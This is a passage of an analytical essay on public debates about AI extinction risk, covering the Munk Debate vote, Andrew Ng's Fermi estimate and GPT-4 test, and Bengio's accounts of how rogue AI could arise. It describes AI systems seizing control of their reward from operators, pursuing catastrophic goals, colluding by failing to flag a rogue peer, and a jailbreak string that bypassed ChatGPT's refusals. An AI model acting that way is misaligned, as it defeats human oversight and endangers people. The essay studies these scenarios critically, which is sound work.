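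Those precedents are weaker than they look. The US government paid for Orion, as LeCun himself noted, so one funder could end it. Many rival companies build AI, and any that stops loses business to those that continue. In an online discussion of the debate, Krueger made the related objection that companies will provide too little protection from extinction because it is a common good. Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million and spares the world $1 billion in expected harm, of which the company would have suffered $1 million. The company would lose $9 million by taking the precaution, even though the world as a whole would benefit far more than that.

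Bengio replied on stage that if LeCun was proposing solutions, then "there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

Mitchell rejected the motion more completely. She called a malevolent superintelligence unrealistic for the foreseeable future. She also repeated her objection to the idea of a brilliant machine with a foolish goal, arguing that if people asked it to fix climate change, it would realise that they wanted to survive. The other side replied that intelligence can serve any purpose, and that a cleverer Hitler would have been worse. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed the usual answer, that such a machine might understand what people wanted and not care.

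Mitchell was at her best when examining evidence. She told Griffiths about a New York Times story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about why it needed help. When she looked into it, she found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even use the web. A person had typed in every step and suggested using a worker from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. This is a good reason to distrust dramatic anecdotes about AI, though correcting one of them does little to help predict what later systems will do.

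Mitchell also pointed out that researchers had made similar predictions about superintelligence in the 1950s and 1960s and had been wrong. As a counterexample, Tegmark told Griffiths that most AI researchers had recently thought machines were decades away from mastering language. Experts have therefore both overestimated and underestimated progress, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including Mitchell's. When someone compared the danger to a teapot orbiting among the planets, which nobody can disprove, Bengio replied that there is no evidence for the teapot but plenty that machines are becoming more intelligent.

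Much of the disagreement was over who had to prove what. Mitchell wanted scientific evidence of an existential threat before anyone claimed there was one. Tegmark wanted AI companies to prove their systems safe before release, as drug companies must. But he was proposing a rule for selling products, and requiring companies to prove their products safe doesn't make it more likely that those products are deadly.

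Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction is itself harmful because attention is limited. She accepted that AI could spread disinformation, worsen bias and put people out of work, but thought speculation about superintelligence distracted people from these better-documented harms. In her closing statement she criticised Hinton for playing down misinformation and bias while emphasising the risk of machines taking over. She worried that unfounded fears could lead to restrictions on useful AI, much as unfounded fears about vaccines lead to calls to restrict them.

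LeCun and Mitchell both argued against the motion, but he expected superhuman machines and she thought them too remote to plan for. One speaker compared the panel to people sailing towards a possible waterfall. In this analogy, Bengio warns of the waterfall, Mitchell doubts that it exists, and another passenger, whose view is recognisably LeCun's, expects to find a solution when they get closer. Mitchell's main argument fails if LeCun is right about the technology, but audience members could vote against the motion if they agreed with either speaker.

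### What the motion meant

Griffiths read out Bostrom's definition of existential risk only after the opening statements and rebuttals. The definition clarified what "existential" meant, but not whether "poses a threat" meant that catastrophe was possible or likely.

Tegmark chose the weaker meaning of the motion. "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," he said, according to *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a LessWrong post. LeCun called the risk "negligible", which is compatible with Tegmark's claim. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Since that isn't zero, someone who agreed with LeCun could have voted for the motion as Tegmark explained it. But if the motion meant that catastrophe was more likely than not, even Hinton, who put the risk at 10% to 20%, should have voted against it.

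The motion had no time frame, whereas Mitchell was talking about the foreseeable future, so someone who expected disaster in 2150 could have agreed with her and still voted for the motion.

The votes are therefore a poor guide to how worried people were. Suppose every supporter arrived thinking the risk was 30% and left thinking it was 3%. If they all understood the motion as Tegmark did, none of them would have changed their vote, even though they had moved much closer to LeCun's view. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a motion about slowing AI research, or about publishing the most advanced models, would have been better. Voters would have had a clearer idea of what such a motion meant.

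### The vote

At the start, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. After the closing statements the voting app failed. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, couldn't see a clear winner and called it a draw for the time being. The organisers then emailed ballots to ticket holders.

Reports of the result differed. Karl von Wendt (2023), who does public outreach on AI risk, first reported 61% to 39% in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. A reader then posted the organisers' updated count of 64% to 36%, which gave the skeptics a four-point gain. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also reported four points. The official page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Rounding could explain the one-point difference. If support fell from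 67.4% to 63.6%, those figures would round to 67% and 64%, three points apart, but the fall of 3.8 points would round to four.

On 28 June, Munk Debates (2023) summarised The Hub's report on the result by saying that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote doesn't show this. Three points is a net shift, the number of people who moved one way minus the number who moved the other way. Very different evenings could have produced it:

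| What happened | Moved from for to against | Moved from against to for | Final vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people moved, all one way | 3% of audience | 0% | 64% |
| Many people moved, both ways | 20% | 17% | 64% |
| 9% of each side switched | 6% | 3% | 64% |
| Nobody switched, but opponents returned more ballots | 0% | 0% | 64% |

The third row is based on a point that the podcaster Robert Wiblin raised on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the larger side has more people to lose. If p is the share voting for the motion and a fraction s of each side switches, the new share is p + s(1 − 2p). With p at 0.67 and s at 0.09, that is about 0.64, so the skeptics would still have won even though both sides were equally easy to persuade. A tie would require half of each side to switch, so this effect is unlikely to explain the close show of hands.

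The last row matters because different people may have voted the second time. One attendee wrote that the voting page wouldn't load and expected far fewer votes at the end than at the start. If 50% of supporters and 57% of opponents returned their ballots, support would have dropped from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind. Chance could also explain the shift. If 500 ballots had come back from a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would have been about four points, but nobody seems to have published the actual number of ballots.

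The result shows that most people who returned ballots still supported the motion, and that neither team produced a large net swing among them. It can't show how many of the 92% changed their minds, which the organisers could only have learned by matching each person's first vote with their second.

### How the speakers missed each other

Byrnes (2023), the critic of LeCun's AI design, wrote the most useful analysis of the debate in *Munk AI debate*. He thinks AI has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, so he isn't neutral, but some of his sharpest criticism is of his own side. He identified five ways in which the speakers talked past each other:

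1. They treated efforts to solve the problem differently. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that somebody would. Byrnes compares this to fires, which rarely spread through a modern city. An outsider can say that they aren't much of a problem, but the fire chief thinks about them constantly.

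2. They drifted into arguing about when dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. If astronomers saw a giant meteor due in 2123, Byrnes says, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

3. Both teams gave real arguments in ways that also created a mood for or against AI. Byrnes thinks this is probably a good way to win debates and a bad way to find the truth.

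4. All four speakers, and Griffiths, slipped from whether the risk exists into what governments should do. Byrnes himself thinks the risk is very large but was weakly against the proposed ban on big training runs.

5. Mitchell moved from whether the risk is real to whether it deserves attention.

Byrnes doesn't think the first caused much confusion, but it helps explain why Bengio's short reply to LeCun didn't end the argument. LeCun could accept that engineers have work to do and still predict that they will succeed.

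Byrnes complained that Bengio came close to accepting that AI is worth worrying about only if superhuman machines could arrive within 20 years. But before the debate, Bengio had told Griffiths that people should start work "whether it's three years or 30 years".

Byrnes made three objections to Mitchell's distraction argument. First, by her logic everything distracts from everything else, so climate change would be a distraction from obesity. Second, present and future harms can share causes, since nobody can easily inspect what a large trained model is doing, whether it recommends videos or plans an attack. Third, she assumed that the motion was false, since a 10% chance of extinction would obviously deserve attention even if it took some away from misinformation.

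The last objection is the strongest, but it isn't entirely fair to Mitchell, who had separately argued that the risk was negligible. If she was right, she could sensibly add that talking about it has downsides, but those downsides aren't evidence that the risk is small. She would also need separate evidence for the claim about attention, such as a fall in funding or press coverage for work on bias as extinction became a bigger topic. Neither team seems to have offered any.

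A reader objected that priorities do matter, since a government that spent billions rescuing one man from Mars would be neglecting better causes. Byrnes agreed, but doubted that Mitchell was sincerely trying to rank problems. He suspected that arguments about distraction are partly about status, because drawing attention to one cause raises the standing of the people who work on it, at the expense of others. He may be right about many such arguments, but he had no particular evidence about Mitchell, and the same suspicion would apply to people who warn about extinction.

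Byrnes also proposed cruxes, including LeCun's belief that he knows roughly how to build a human-level machine that stays subservient. If LeCun gave that up, his claim that good people's AI will defeat bad people's AI would also be in doubt, since there might be no powerful good AI to do it. This crux is promising because other researchers can examine the design it depends on.

For Mitchell, he listed four propositions he would try to persuade her of:

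- Nobody should be 99% sure that a given AI capability is more than 30 years away.
- Thirty years is still the foreseeable future.
- A machine can have common sense about facts without caring about right and wrong.
- Something can be an existential risk even if nobody has a tested mathematical model of it.

On stage, Mitchell had given no number of years, so the first two are partly guesses about her view, though reasonable ones. People plan pensions and power stations 30 years ahead, and Byrnes points out that AI researchers are working on many ideas besides language models, including some meant to supply the abilities critics say are missing. A reader added that a proponent needs only something like a 5% chance of human-level AI within 20 years to make safety urgent, whereas an optimist who relies on timing needs that chance to be close to zero. Another replied that if a tiny probability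 of enormous harm is enough to settle any decision, people will end up acting on any sufficiently frightening story.

To illustrate the last proposition, Byrnes imagined astronomers watching an alien fleet approach Earth. No tested model could give the probability that the aliens would wipe people out, but nobody would call it negligible. He is right that Mitchell would be asking too much if she demanded such a model. But his astronomers can see the fleet, and Mitchell objects that nobody has seen anything equivalent in AI. Bengio would answer that the steady improvement of AI systems is the equivalent. The thought experiment doesn't settle their disagreement about what that improvement is evidence of.

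### Did Bengio and Tegmark lose?

Von Wendt expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily and was unpleasantly surprised. He admitted he was "heavily biased" and thought LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments, so he tried to explain the result by how the two teams presented their cases.

He suggested that Mitchell's complete rejection of the risk made LeCun seem moderate, which could have attracted undecided voters. Her appeals to past panics about technology were also familiar to everyone, whereas the idea of instrumental goals takes time to explain. He recommended that proponents set out their theoretical framework at the start and answer such appeals directly. He thought a more extreme partner, such as Yudkowsky, might have made Bengio look moderate.

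Readers disputed nearly every part of this. Some said the broken voting system and the small shift left no clear defeat to explain. Von Wendt agreed that the result was inconclusive but compared the debate to warning people that their building is on fire. He argued that you have lost if even a few of them decide to stay inside. The comparison assumes that the danger is real, which was the question being debated.

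Others challenged his distinction between the proponents' logical arguments and the skeptics' "heuristics", or rules of thumb. One reader pointed out that Tegmark's history of ever deadlier weapons was also a rule of thumb. Von Wendt replied that Tegmark's case didn't depend on it. The reader preferred to treat all the arguments as evidence and ask how strong each one was. That is the better approach, because past false alarms and past growth in destructive power are both relevant but weak evidence about a machine nobody has built.

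The same reader, a self-described skeptic of AI doom, also rated the speakers, and put Bengio first because he was calm, admitted uncertainty and concentrated on misuse. LeCun did better than expected, though he may have misled people by not making clear that his safe design was speculative. Mitchell made some good points but seemed unprepared for the replies. The reader put Tegmark last for relying on authority and repeatedly asking his opponents for probabilities, which the reader thought would annoy outsiders. Few people supported replacing Tegmark with Yudkowsky, and one commenter suggested Russell.

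Von Wendt's essay also wrongly listed a 10% to 50% chance of existential catastrophe as Bengio's estimate, and Bengio wrote in to correct it. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. The difference is large because someone can think superhuman AI is quite likely and still expect people to control it.

Von Wendt also thought that LeCun and Mitchell seemed unfamiliar with standard ideas such as instrumental goals. That can't be right about LeCun, who had argued with Russell about instrumental goals in 2019, and it is unlikely to be right about Mitchell, who had also debated Russell. Opening with the theory, as von Wendt advised, might have helped the audience, but LeCun and Mitchell had already heard the argument and rejected it.

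The theory might not have persuaded every listener either. One commenter, who put the existential risk from AI at 0.01% at most, accepted that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but thought this showed only that a dangerous machine was possible. The commenter wanted evidence that anyone was likely to build one. Another reader, who already agreed with much of what LeCun and Mitchell said, moved towards Bengio's position after watching, mostly because the skeptics had made only points the reader already knew.

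## Andrew Ng's request for arguments and what followed, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, the month of the Munk Debate, Andrew Ng asked people to try to change his mind about AI extinction risk. In his letter *Existential Risk?*, he said he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" because he thought so highly of some of the people who were worried. He was already speaking with a few people, asked readers to suggest others and promised to report back. He made the same appeal in a Twitter video, saying "I have to admit, I don't get it," according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*.

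Ng had already compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015. In his letter, he cited the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology sets off a moral panic, and noted that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had given similar warnings when deep learning took off. But he acknowledged that this time prominent scientists shared the concern.

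People discussing the request online suggested several people who could explain the arguments to Ng, including Bengio. One commenter suggested giving him three separate cases: someone orders an AI to destroy humanity, someone orders it to help humanity and it goes wrong, and someone gives it a harmless job and it does terrible damage along the way.

### The conversation with Hinton

Ng soon recorded a conversation with Hinton. The two men agreed on two points, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*. The first was that AI researchers need to reach a consensus on the main dangers, as climate scientists have on global warming. Hinton said that while researchers disagree, other people can "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". (The magazine also has Hinton backing the March 2023 pause letter, but Fortune's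 *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) lists him among those who sat it out.)

The second point was that language models understand the world to some extent. Hinton argued that a model predicts the next word by turning words into features and working out how the features interact. He thinks brains do much the same, and he calls this process understanding. In August, Ng confirmed in *Does AI Understand the World?* (Ng, 2023) that he agreed, though he noted that there is no accepted scientific test for understanding.

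Ng's evidence was an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a GPT-style network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The training data contained only strings such as "d3 c5 f6", with no rules or description of the eight-by-eight board. The network learned to predict the next move fairly well, and the researchers found that the activity of its internal units captured the current position and the legal moves. Ng concluded that the network had built a model of the game, and he had little doubt that models trained on human text do something similar.

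Ng sided with Hinton on whether language models understand, against LeCun, who holds that they lack world models. Marcus took LeCun's side that November and said Hinton had no real argument on understanding, "just an intuition". Although Ng shared Hinton's view of the models, he still saw no route to extinction. By December, he was citing their understanding as a reason for calm, arguing that a model that understands people knows they don't want it to hurt anyone.

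The comparison with climate science is of limited help. Climate scientists converged because independent measurements agreed, and nobody has comparable measurements of extinction risk. If AI researchers agreed mainly to give policymakers a clear message, policymakers would learn less than they do from honest disagreement.

### What Ng heard

Ng reported back at Halloween in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in his newsletter, The Batch. He had sought out people who were worried about extinction and asked how they thought it could happen. His two examples of their answers were that somebody might use AI to create a bioweapon and that an AI system might wipe people out inadvertently, as people have done to other species without realising it.

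Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", and that he could not disprove this any more than he could prove that Earth's radio signals won't attract murderous aliens.

The complaint has some force, because a comparison with extinct species leaves out most of what an engineer would ask: which system is involved, what job it is doing, what it has access to, and why nobody stopped it. Other researchers have made the same complaint. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in a survey because it asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

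Neither of Ng's examples is the off-switch argument that Russell made to LeCun in 2019. Either the people Ng asked didn't explain it to him, which would be a surprising omission, or he heard it and didn't think it worth passing on. He doesn't name the people he spoke to, so readers can't check which.

An argument that is too vague to assess should leave the listener unsure, but Ng seems to have remained as confident as before. He only needed to give a rough probability, not prove a negative, and he gave one within weeks.

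### Who gains from fear

Ng gave a specific example of harm done by the fear itself. High-school students taking courses from Kira Learning, a company backed by his investment firm, AI Fund, had said they were apprehensive about AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction. He accepted that many worried people were sincere, but said others had a financial incentive to frighten the public: speakers who earn fees, nonprofits that raise funds and legislators who collect campaign contributions.

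He made his best-known charge that same week, telling The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies didn't want to compete with open-source AI and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", as Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) reported. He said lobbyists had used this fear as "a weapon" to argue for laws that would damage open source. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him calling proposals to license AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

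Hinton replied on X that Ng was describing the danger as a big-tech conspiracy, and countered that "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." LeCun sided with Ng, but said that "lying" was a big word he hadn't used and that he thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried, though wrong, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. The dispute doesn't seem to have ended any friendships, as Ng posted a photograph of himself at Hinton's retirement party.

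Ng's charge, like LeCun's against the academics, is strongest if it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. If a licence costs $10 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends everything it has. If a law also makes developers liable for what others do with copies of a model, a company that keeps its model private can comply far more easily than one that publishes it. The large company therefore gains from such laws even if its chief executive is sincerely worried about AI risk.

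Musk replied to Ng that the danger came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". A law covering only those clusters would not directly affect most start-ups, but it could still hurt them, because many build their products on free models that others trained at great expense.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reasoned in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024) that if talk of extinction helped Big Tech, the industry's leaders should be the keenest to promote it. He found that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to say explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had dismissed such worries, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill.

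That is good evidence against a conspiracy of the largest companies, but weaker evidence against a narrower charge about the specialist AI companies whose heads signed the extinction statement. One commenter told Lovely that Sam Altman's record is consistent with his having used the danger to win support for OpenAI, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely accepted that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had believed his warnings in 2015. Opposition to SB 1047 doesn't disprove the charge either, since a company can favour a licence its rivals can't afford and still fight a law that lets the state sue it.

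Hinton's reply shows that he wasn't speaking for Google, but leaves open what any company's lobbyists wanted. Ng hadn't claimed that every worried scientist was acting for a company.

The larger problem with the charge is that a motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because it benefits either way, its warning carries no information and listeners should disregard it. But that gives them no reason to think the danger less likely than the other evidence suggests, and that evidence includes Hinton's and Bengio's arguments. Ng has interests too, since his companies teach AI and invest in it, and so gain when students are keen and models are free, but this doesn't make his arguments any worse.

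### One in 10 million

On 6 December 2023 Ng took part in the eighth AI Insight Forum, which was about doomsday scenarios. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues hosted the forum series in Washington. Bengio and Malo Bourgon, head of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also submitted statements.

Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, proposed replacing "it could happen" with a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that lists the steps a catastrophe requires, estimates the probability of each and multiplies them. He did this for an AI takeover that ends in extinction within 100 years. The table compares his figures with a more pessimistic set, included only for illustration.

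| Step | Ng's estimate | A more worried estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | less than 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Other leading systems don't raise the alarm or stop it | less than 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | less than 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| All three | less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

Ng pointed out that at one in 10 million per century, people could expect to wait about a billion years for this kind of extinction. He called the calculation hypothetical, said he had made "debatable assumptions" and wanted a more rigorous study, but he still believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small". His figure covers only takeover, not the total extinction risk from AI, since he gave no number for an AI-assisted bioweapon.

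His first step is the most demanding because it covers every leading system that anyone builds in a century. If companies release ten a year, that makes 1,000 systems. To keep the chance that at least one goes rogue below one in 1,000, each system's chance of going rogue must be at most about one in a million.

A week after the forum, in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023), Ng described an experiment he had done that bears on this step. GPT-4 lets users supply functions, small programs that the model can call. Ng gave it one that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and said that humans are their biggest cause. He tried numerous versions of the prompt, and GPT-4 never called the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

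Ng's test was sensible and, like Thorstad's later conversation with GPT-4o about curing cancer, it counts against the crudest version of the worry, in which a machine takes a badly worded order literally. But it can't support a figure like one in 1,000. If something doesn't happen in n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hundred refusals would still be consistent with a 3% chance of compliance, and Ng would have needed about 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1%, even for that one model and that kind of prompt.

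Ng gave separate reasons for doubting the bioweapon route. He appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that if a tool speeds up a step that takes 10% of the effort, at least 90% of the effort remains. That is true of total effort, but an attacker may be stuck on a single step that needs rare expertise, and help with that step could make an otherwise impossible project possible, even if it still took a long time. Ng said he had seen no evidence that AI helped this much with the whole process, and thought this danger deserved more study than any other doomsday scenario.

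### Bengio before the same senators

Bengio (2023) told the forum in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that catastrophic outcomes were "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He gave no probability, and he conceded that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers haven't reproduced in a laboratory.

Ng's example was a machine that misunderstands an order to cut emissions. Bengio described three other ways in which a system could end up with a harmful goal:

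- Somebody could deliberately tell a powerful system to preserve itself above all else. Some AI researchers have said publicly that they would like such machines to replace humanity.
- Developers don't know how to install safety constraints reliably. Researchers had already found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer questions it was supposed to refuse, including requests for instructions on building weapons.
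- Developers train systems by rewarding good behaviour, and a capable enough system might come to want the reward itself and take control from its operators to secure it.

The two statements are most similar on Ng's second step, in which he relied on other leading systems to catch a rogue one. Bengio wanted several publicly funded laboratories in different democracies so that, if one lost control of its AI, the others could help with defence. But he thought researchers had to learn how to align the defending AIs first.

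That matters for the multiplication because each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If developers train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that sends one rogue may well exist in the others, and they could fail to raise the alarm for the same reason. A 1% chance that the defenders fail may be reasonable in general but far too low once a system has gone rogue.

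Ng and Bengio also used analogies to give the senators opposite advice on regulation. Ng compared a large AI model to a high-horsepower motor, which can drive a car or a dangerous medical device, and wanted governments to regulate the device, not the motor. Bengio, like Tegmark at the Munk Debate, compared the most powerful models to new drugs, and thought a regulator should decide whether a company may publish one. Each analogy assumes much of its author's conclusion, since a motor can't pursue a goal, and people test drugs because they already know that drugs can kill.

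### What it would take to move him

Suppose that Ng held the figure of one in 10 million in earnest, and that a colleague hoped to bring him up to 1%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the size of the task:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

To raise the probability that an AI takeover will wipe people out this century from one in 10 million to 1%, Ng would need evidence roughly 100,000 times more likely if that claim is true than if it is false. One in 10 million is odds of 1 to 9,999,999 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so the odds would have to rise by a factor of about 101,000.

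No single conversation supplies that. Even on the generous assumption that a scientist of Hinton's standing is ten times as likely to be alarmed if the danger is real than if it isn't, learning of his alarm would move Ng only from one in 10 million to one in a million. To reach 1%, Ng would need five independent pieces of evidence that strong. Hinton's and Bengio's views are not independent, since they know each other and the same arguments. Someone who started at one in 1,000 would need only one such piece of evidence to reach 1%. Two people can therefore hear the same conversation, weigh it equally fairly and leave with estimates of 1% and one in a million.

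An argument can work faster if it exposes a mistake in the calculation. If Ng came to agree that when one system goes rogue there is an even chance that the others fail too, his second figure would rise from 1% to 50%, raising his total fiftyfold. He had more or less invited such challenges by publishing his steps, and he asked Congress to fund agencies such as the Department of Energy to write detailed scenarios and estimate the chance of each. Proponents had a better chance of persuading him by disputing his three numbers than by appealing to his respect for Hinton.

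### Can such a low figure be defended?

A very low probability can be well founded. Astronomers can assign one to a giant asteroid strike because they can count craters and survey the sky. Ng had no comparable data and relied on judgement and on a warning from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about a tsunami picture tsunamis and so overestimate the danger. That is a fair point about vivid stories, but splitting a story into steps has its own bias. Someone who gives each step a cautious-looking low number can reach almost any total, and any route nobody thought to list counts as zero.

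A low estimate should also account for the chance that the calculation behind it is wrong. Suppose Ng is 99% sure that his calculation is sound, and that the risk is 1% if it isn't. His overall estimate should then be about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is 1,000 times his figure of one in 10 million. To stay near that figure, he would have to put the chance of a serious mistake at no more than about one in 100,000. Few people could claim that much confidence in a forecast covering a century of technology, and Ng didn't claim it. He called his own assumptions debatable.

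With eight billion people alive, a one in 10 million chance of human extinction over a century means 800 expected deaths, which would hardly justify a Senate forum, while a one in 10,000 chance means 800,000.

Doubts about the calculation also count against confident high figures, so they give proponents little support. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton has put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at 20% within 20 years. "Catastrophic" may include disasters short of extinction, but the figure is still two million times Ng's, and Hinton also has no record of past events, comparable to impact craters, on which to base it. Ng was right to tell the senators that averaging experts' opinions is no substitute for working through the steps. Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity Again* reports that LeCun had answered Hinton's complaint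 about equally qualified experts by saying he thought their assumptions were wrong. Ng had mostly said that he couldn't find the assumptions, which is a reason to keep asking for them.

### The later letters

Ng focused increasingly on why people feared AI. In January 2024, in The Batch's *AI Jobs Proliferate, Big Compute Giveaway, Generated Video Upgrade*, he wrote that large businesses and individuals had pushed the message that AI might cause extinction, and "[u]nfortunately they succeeded" in frightening people. He preferred to ask whether the world is better off with more intelligence or less. Most proponents of the risk arguments would say more, if people can control it, so his question doesn't address their doubts about control.

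*The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng's next Halloween letter in The Batch, tried to explain why people who know a lot about AI warn of extinction. Besides money and attention, he blamed commitment and consistency bias, in which someone gives a mild warning, receives praise, gives a stronger one and then feels obliged to stand by it. He said he had watched this happen. He may well have, but the same bias could keep a skeptic from changing their mind, and by then Ng had been publicly calling the fears overblown for more than a year. He acknowledged in the letter that anyone's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

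In June 2023, Ng asked how AI could lead to extinction. By February 2025, he wanted people to stop using the term "AI safety", the name of the field that studies that question. In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (Ng, 2025), he argued that AI isn't inherently unsafe and that people should talk about responsible AI instead. He was responding to a speech in Paris by US Vice President J.D. Vance, who had said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Ng was thrilled that the government was focusing on opportunities.

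## Bengio's written replies to the skeptics

Bengio posted *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) on his website two weeks before Ng asked, in June 2023, how AI could lead to human extinction. The post answers that question with numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims, and rebuts the obvious counter-arguments. He then wrote two catalogues of objections and replies. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) appeared two days after the Munk Debate, and *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) followed a year later.

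### How a rogue machine could come about

Bengio starts from the two hypotheses that he also defended at the Munk Debate: machines can reach human-level intelligence, and a computer able to learn as well as a person would soon surpass people. He derives three claims from them:

1. Somebody could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals on its own, since reinforcement learning already produces goal-directed systems.
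2. Such an AI would be "potentially rogue", meaning that it could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, unless its goals guarantee that it avoids harming people.
3. Somebody could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers know the principles of superintelligence.

All three claims are about what could happen, so Mitchell could accept them and still think the prospect too remote to plan for. The argument therefore depends on Bengio's reasons for expecting someone to build a rogue AI. He thought this would happen fastest if a person who wanted to destroy humanity told a machine to do it. Hatred, cults and psychosis already produce violence, he wrote, but the people involved rarely have the means to kill on a large scale, which a public recipe for a rogue AI would give them.

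Bengio's other scenarios don't require malice. An army might give a cyberwar system too much freedom, or competition between companies might favour ever more autonomous products. A system might also discover "wireheading", which means seizing control of its own reward. The term comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to get pleasure from a wire in its brain, and keeps pressing until it starves. Bengio later warned the senators about the same danger. In the post he compared it to companies that lobby for laws to increase their profits without doing anything more useful. A month earlier, LeCun had cited corporate law to Yudkowsky as evidence that people can set objectives for superintelligent entities, whereas Bengio mostly saw its loopholes.

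A rogue superintelligence might easily defeat the humanity of 2023, but the post overlooks that by the time anyone can build one, people will probably have other AI systems of nearly the same ability to help defend them. Bengio later tried to address this gap. His remedies were also demanding: a ban on giving autonomy to systems more powerful than GPT-4, much less inequality, mental health care for the whole planet and an end to war.

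### Two catalogues and a poll

Bengio wrote the FAQ as a dialogue in which someone who sees no reason to worry asks 23 questions and someone who is worried answers them. He said he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". The 2024 essay has 13 headings, each addressed to a group of doubters. By then he had debated LeCun repeatedly and was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety. In both essays he argues that people should prepare for the bad cases because nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive or how it will behave.

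Before the questions in the FAQ, he asks readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that society and its laws don't change:

- P_A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- P_B: if so, someone will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic.
- P_C: if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
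- P_D: even then, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

Bengio gives no numbers of his own. Suppose a reader chooses 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The term in square brackets is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 4.75%. If the reader decides that misalignment will never happen and sets P_C to zero, the risk falls only to 4.5%, because deliberate misuse is enough to bring about the dangerous situation. LeCun and Russell spent most of their 2019 argument on whether a machine would acquire dangerous subgoals by itself, which makes little difference to this reader's total. Defence matters far more, since raising P_D from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the risk tenfold.

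Bengio suggests averaging the result over many experts' answers. This needs care. Bates points out in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, that "means are misleading" when the estimates span several orders of magnitude. If one expert in ten puts the risk at 30% and the other nine put it at 0.1%, the average is about 3%, thirty times what most of them believe. A government that thinks any of the ten could be right should still plan around the average, but it shouldn't tell the public that experts put the risk at 3%.

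At the end of the FAQ, Bengio asks readers to fill in the poll again. Comparing their two sets of answers would have tested persuasion better than the vote at the Munk Debate, because it could show who had changed their mind and on which step of the argument. He didn't publish such a comparison.

### Far off, or safe by design

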